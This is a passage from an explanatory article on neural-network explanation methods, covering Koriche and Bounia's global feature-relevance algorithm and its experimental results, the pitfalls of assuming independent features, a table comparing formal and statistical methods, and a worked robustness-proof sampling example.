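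The global version is easier to approximate because it averages over x. Koriche and Bounia write the classifier as a weighted sum of standard patterns, each involving certain features, much as Fourier analysis writes a sound as a sum of tones. W(K) is the sum of the squared weights of all patterns that involve only features in K. The squared weights add up to 1, so at most 100 weights can be 0.1 or larger, however many features there are. An algorithm can search for the large weights and ignore the rest.

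At a single input, by contrast, the weighted patterns add up without squaring. A hundred patterns with weights of 0.01 can add up to 1 if they all have the same sign at that input, whereas the squares of their weights add up to only 0.01. Patterns that hardly matter on average can therefore determine the answer for one applicant.

The algorithm first finds the large weights by running the classifier on chosen inputs, then drops features with little influence, and finally tries every small set of the remaining features. Its answer is within ε of the best possible relevance with probability at least 1 − δ. The running time grows polynomially with the number of features but exponentially with k. The proof also assumes that the features are independent and take a limited number of values.

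### How the global method performed

Koriche and Bounia tested the algorithm on nine datasets with 8 to 20 yes-or-no features, using networks with 100 hidden neurons. The algorithm found the best set in 246 of 270 runs. A greedy search, which repeatedly adds the single most helpful feature, found it in 211 runs, and its result was never more than 0.018 worse than the best set. The greedy search took a fraction of a second, while the new algorithm took 4 to 41 minutes per run for sets of five features on the five datasets reported in detail.

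The new algorithm did much better than the greedy search on artificial labels that depend on whether a hidden group of features contains an even or odd number of ones. No feature in the group helps predict the label until all the others are known. The new algorithm succeeded in all 130 runs, while the greedy search succeeded in only 7 of the 120 runs with at least two features in the group. The greedy search seems good enough for ordinary tables, unless there is reason to expect strong interactions between features.

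The formal guarantee was weak in these experiments. Koriche and Bounia set ε to 0.35, but the relevance of any set lies between 0.5 and 1, so an answer within 0.35 of the best may be poor. They also used a hundredth of the samples the proof requires. The good results are therefore experimental evidence and do not follow from the theorem. With about 60 features, a run took several hours, and no feature passed the test for influence.

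Assuming that features are independent can also bring impossible inputs into the calculation. For COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, the best three features were whether a person is over 31, whether they have more than two prior offences, and whether they are under 25. Because the method treats these features as independent, the calculation includes people who are both over 31 and under 25. Shuffling the columns of a table before averaging SHAP values causes the same problem.

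### Comparing the methods

| Method | Coverage | Guarantee | Cost | What a person must still interpret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX, FAME | surroundings of one input | proof that the prediction stays the same | seconds to hours per input | what the fixed pixels show, and whether ε is realistic |
| EVA | surroundings of one input | valid limits on the output, but not an exact score; no guarantee on ImageNet | milliseconds for a digit, a minute for an ImageNet photograph | what the highlighted area shows |
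| Abstract interpretation | the whole domain, if the limits are precise enough | proof | about 2 seconds for six inputs and 12 hidden neurons | whether the combinations of inputs can occur |
| Sobol indices | the whole domain, on average | statistical estimate | about N(d + 2) runs | whether the average hides a rare condition |
| Global probabilistic explanations | the whole domain, on average | within ε of the best set, with probability 1 − δ | 4 to 41 minutes for 8 to 20 features | what the network predicts for each combination of the chosen features |

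All of these methods need access to the network, so an outside auditor who has only a sample of decisions cannot use them. The proofs also require the network's weights, whereas the statistical methods only require the ability to run it.

For an image network, an evaluator can combine proofs with random sampling. Suppose the claim is that changing the background of a car photograph by up to 3% per pixel never alters the prediction. The evaluator marks the car in each of 300 random photographs and runs the solver once per photograph, with the car's pixels fixed and all the others free to vary within that limit. At the average speed of VeriX's checks on the network with 106,416 ReLUs, this would take about 43 minutes. If all 300 proofs succeed, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the claim fails for less than about 1% of the domain.

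Each proof covers every permitted change to its photograph, and nobody has to interpret a heatmap. A failed proof is less informative, because an incomplete solver may fail to prove a true claim. The proofs also cover only small changes in the background. Snow on the wheels changes the car's own pixels by far more than 3%, so testing for it still requires photographs of cars in snow.
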